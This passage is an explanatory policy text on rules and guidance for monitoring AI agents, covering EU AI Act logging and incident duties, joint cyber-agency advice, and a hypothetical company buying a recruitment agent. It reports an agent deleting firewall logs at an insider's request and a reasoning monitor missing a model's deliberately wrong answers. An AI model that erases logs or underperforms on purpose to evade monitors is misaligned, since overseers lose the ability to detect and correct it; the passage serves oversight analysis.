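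The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for consultation on 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Under the 2026 amendments, reports about many systems built on their maker's own model will go to the EU's AI Office, which passes the information to national authorities. For example, an AI company that sells a recruitment agent built on its own model would report to the AI Office.

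Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments postponed only the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. But Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed part begins to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Any recruitment system now on sale falls under that exemption, so Articles 72 and 73 seem to have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027.

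Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. This duty applies to the model, so it does not entitle customers of an agent built on that model to any logs.

### Advice from the cyber agencies

The most detailed text on monitoring agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which is guidance rather than law. CISA (2026), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and announced it on 1 May 2026.

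The agencies advise organisations to monitor an agent's reasoning, memory and tool calls as well as its inputs and outputs. Software should flag any difference between what an agent says it intends and what it does. Several independent systems should check the agent's reports against system logs, and agents should have no write access to logs.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why logs need this protection. An insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on every machine and to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

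They concede that their advice is hard to follow because agents can work faster than people can monitor them, tools may act outside what the monitoring covers, and logs can be huge and repetitive. They call the relevant standards immature and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that recommendation, the company in Leeds should not have let an agent handle its payroll.

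In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main points in separate advice, suggesting live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. None of this is binding, but a court or an insurer might one day ask why a company ignored it.

| Source | Who it concerns | What it says about monitoring | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk AI | Build in automatic logs and keep those under their control for at least six months | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
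| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Monitor use, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, report problems | Binding from the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI | Collect and analyse performance data after sale | Formally binding since August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | As for Article 72 |
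| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Monitor high-impact AI with periodic human review | Binding on agencies, with a deadline of April 2026 as issued |
| NIST overlays | Any organisation | Adapt existing controls to AI | Advice, in outline only |
| Joint guidance on agents | Any organisation that builds, sells or runs agents | Monitor all operations and compare independent records | Advice, published May 2026 |

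The binding rules mostly tell an organisation to keep records and report failures. Only the advice goes into how to detect a failure.

### A company that buys its agent

Suppose the company in Leeds also has an office in Dublin, where EU law applies. It buys an agent from a supplier that runs the software on its own servers and uses a model from a third company. The Dublin staff use the agent to send payroll documents and sort job applications.

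Sending payroll documents is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company has no duty under Article 26 to log that work. If the agent sends the payroll summary to the wrong firm, the GDPR requires the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the mistake, unless the mistake is unlikely to harm the employees. The company will need the agent's trace to explain what happened, but the GDPR does not require it to have kept one.

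Sorting job applications is on the list of high-risk uses. If the supplier sells the agent for recruitment, the supplier is the provider and the company is the deployer. If the supplier sells a general office assistant and the Dublin staff decide to use it for recruitment, the company becomes the provider, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. It then takes on the duties in Articles 12, 72 and 73 for software it did not write.

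The European Union improved the company's position in 2026. The original supplier must now give a new provider technical documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing. A supplier can avoid this obligation by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The terms of sale could therefore leave the company with all of a provider's duties and no help from the supplier, so the company should check them before using the system on any CVs.

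If the supplier did sell the agent for recruitment, the company has to keep the logs under its control. In a hosted service, those may be only the logs it has exported. The supplier has to keep its own copy for six months, but neither Article 19 nor Article 26 entitles the company to see it. The company must still monitor the agent, so in practice it needs the logs even if the law doesn't count them as under its control.

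Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough. In Ireland, a rejected applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination complaint, and the Workplace Relations Commission can extend that to twelve. A company that deletes its logs after six months could lose them before it hears of the complaint.

Article 25 covers part of the supply chain. It requires the agent's provider to have a written agreement with the company that supplies the model, setting out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendments, breaches of that duty can bring fines. But the agreement is between the two suppliers, so the company in Dublin has to obtain the rest by its own contract:

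| What the company needs | Who holds it | What to ask for in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, tool calls and results, with their text | Agent supplier | Regular export to the company's own store, and at least a year's retention by the supplier |
| The model's written reasoning | Model supplier | Whatever the model supplier releases, and a warning if that changes |
| Model version and standing instructions | Both suppliers | Notice before each change, so that the company can repeat its tests |
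| System calls and network connections on the servers | Agent supplier | Access to these records after an incident |
| Alerts about the agent's behaviour | Both suppliers | Notice within 24 hours, which leaves time to meet the GDPR's 72-hour limit |
| Control over the agent's access | Agent supplier | A way to stop the agent and revoke its credentials at any hour |

Some of this may be unavailable even to a customer willing to pay for it. If the model supplier shows only summaries of the reasoning, the agent supplier cannot pass on more, and the Dublin company cannot follow the cyber agencies' advice to monitor the reasoning. A small customer may also have to accept standard terms. It can still record which files the agent opened and which messages the agent sent, since those actions pass through the customer's own systems.

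The exemption for older systems makes the contract more important. If the supplier put the same type and model of agent on the market before 2 December 2027, neither the supplier nor its customers have duties under these articles until the design changes significantly. The amendments extend this exemption to copies sold later, as long as at least one copy was lawfully on the market before that date. Neither Article 111 nor its explanatory recital mentions replacing the language model behind an agent, although a new model can change the agent's behaviour more than a redesign of its user interface.

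### Should the rules be more detailed?

The postponement of the AI Act is the strongest evidence that the rules should be more detailed. The European Union found that complying without finished standards was a heavier burden than it had expected, and warned that late guidance could lead countries to apply the Act differently. Precise rules would help smaller companies most, because they cannot afford lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means.

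Vague rules also let suppliers comply by keeping records that are of little use. A supplier could log the name and time of every tool call but omit the arguments and results, as OpenTelemetry's conventions do by default, and argue that this meets Article 12.

The European Union dropped the compulsory template for monitoring plans partly to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. A single template would suit neither a hospital's diagnostic software nor a bank's credit model, because they fail in different ways. More logging can conflict with privacy, since a full trace of a recruitment decision contains the applicant's whole CV.

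Technical requirements in a law can go out of date faster than lawmakers can revise them. A 2025 law requiring companies to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning would have looked well founded at the time, but by September 2026 such a monitor missed most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberately wrong answers. Under that law, companies might have kept paying for the required check while neglecting better ones.

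These arguments concern different parts of monitoring, so a law could be strict about records and flexible about detection. The facts an investigator needs have changed little, and lawmakers could list them as they already do for remote identification. For detection, lawmakers could let each company choose its monitor but require it to publish the detection figures that GovAI recommends. Somebody independent would have to choose the test attacks, because companies that chose their own could get better figures by picking easier ones.
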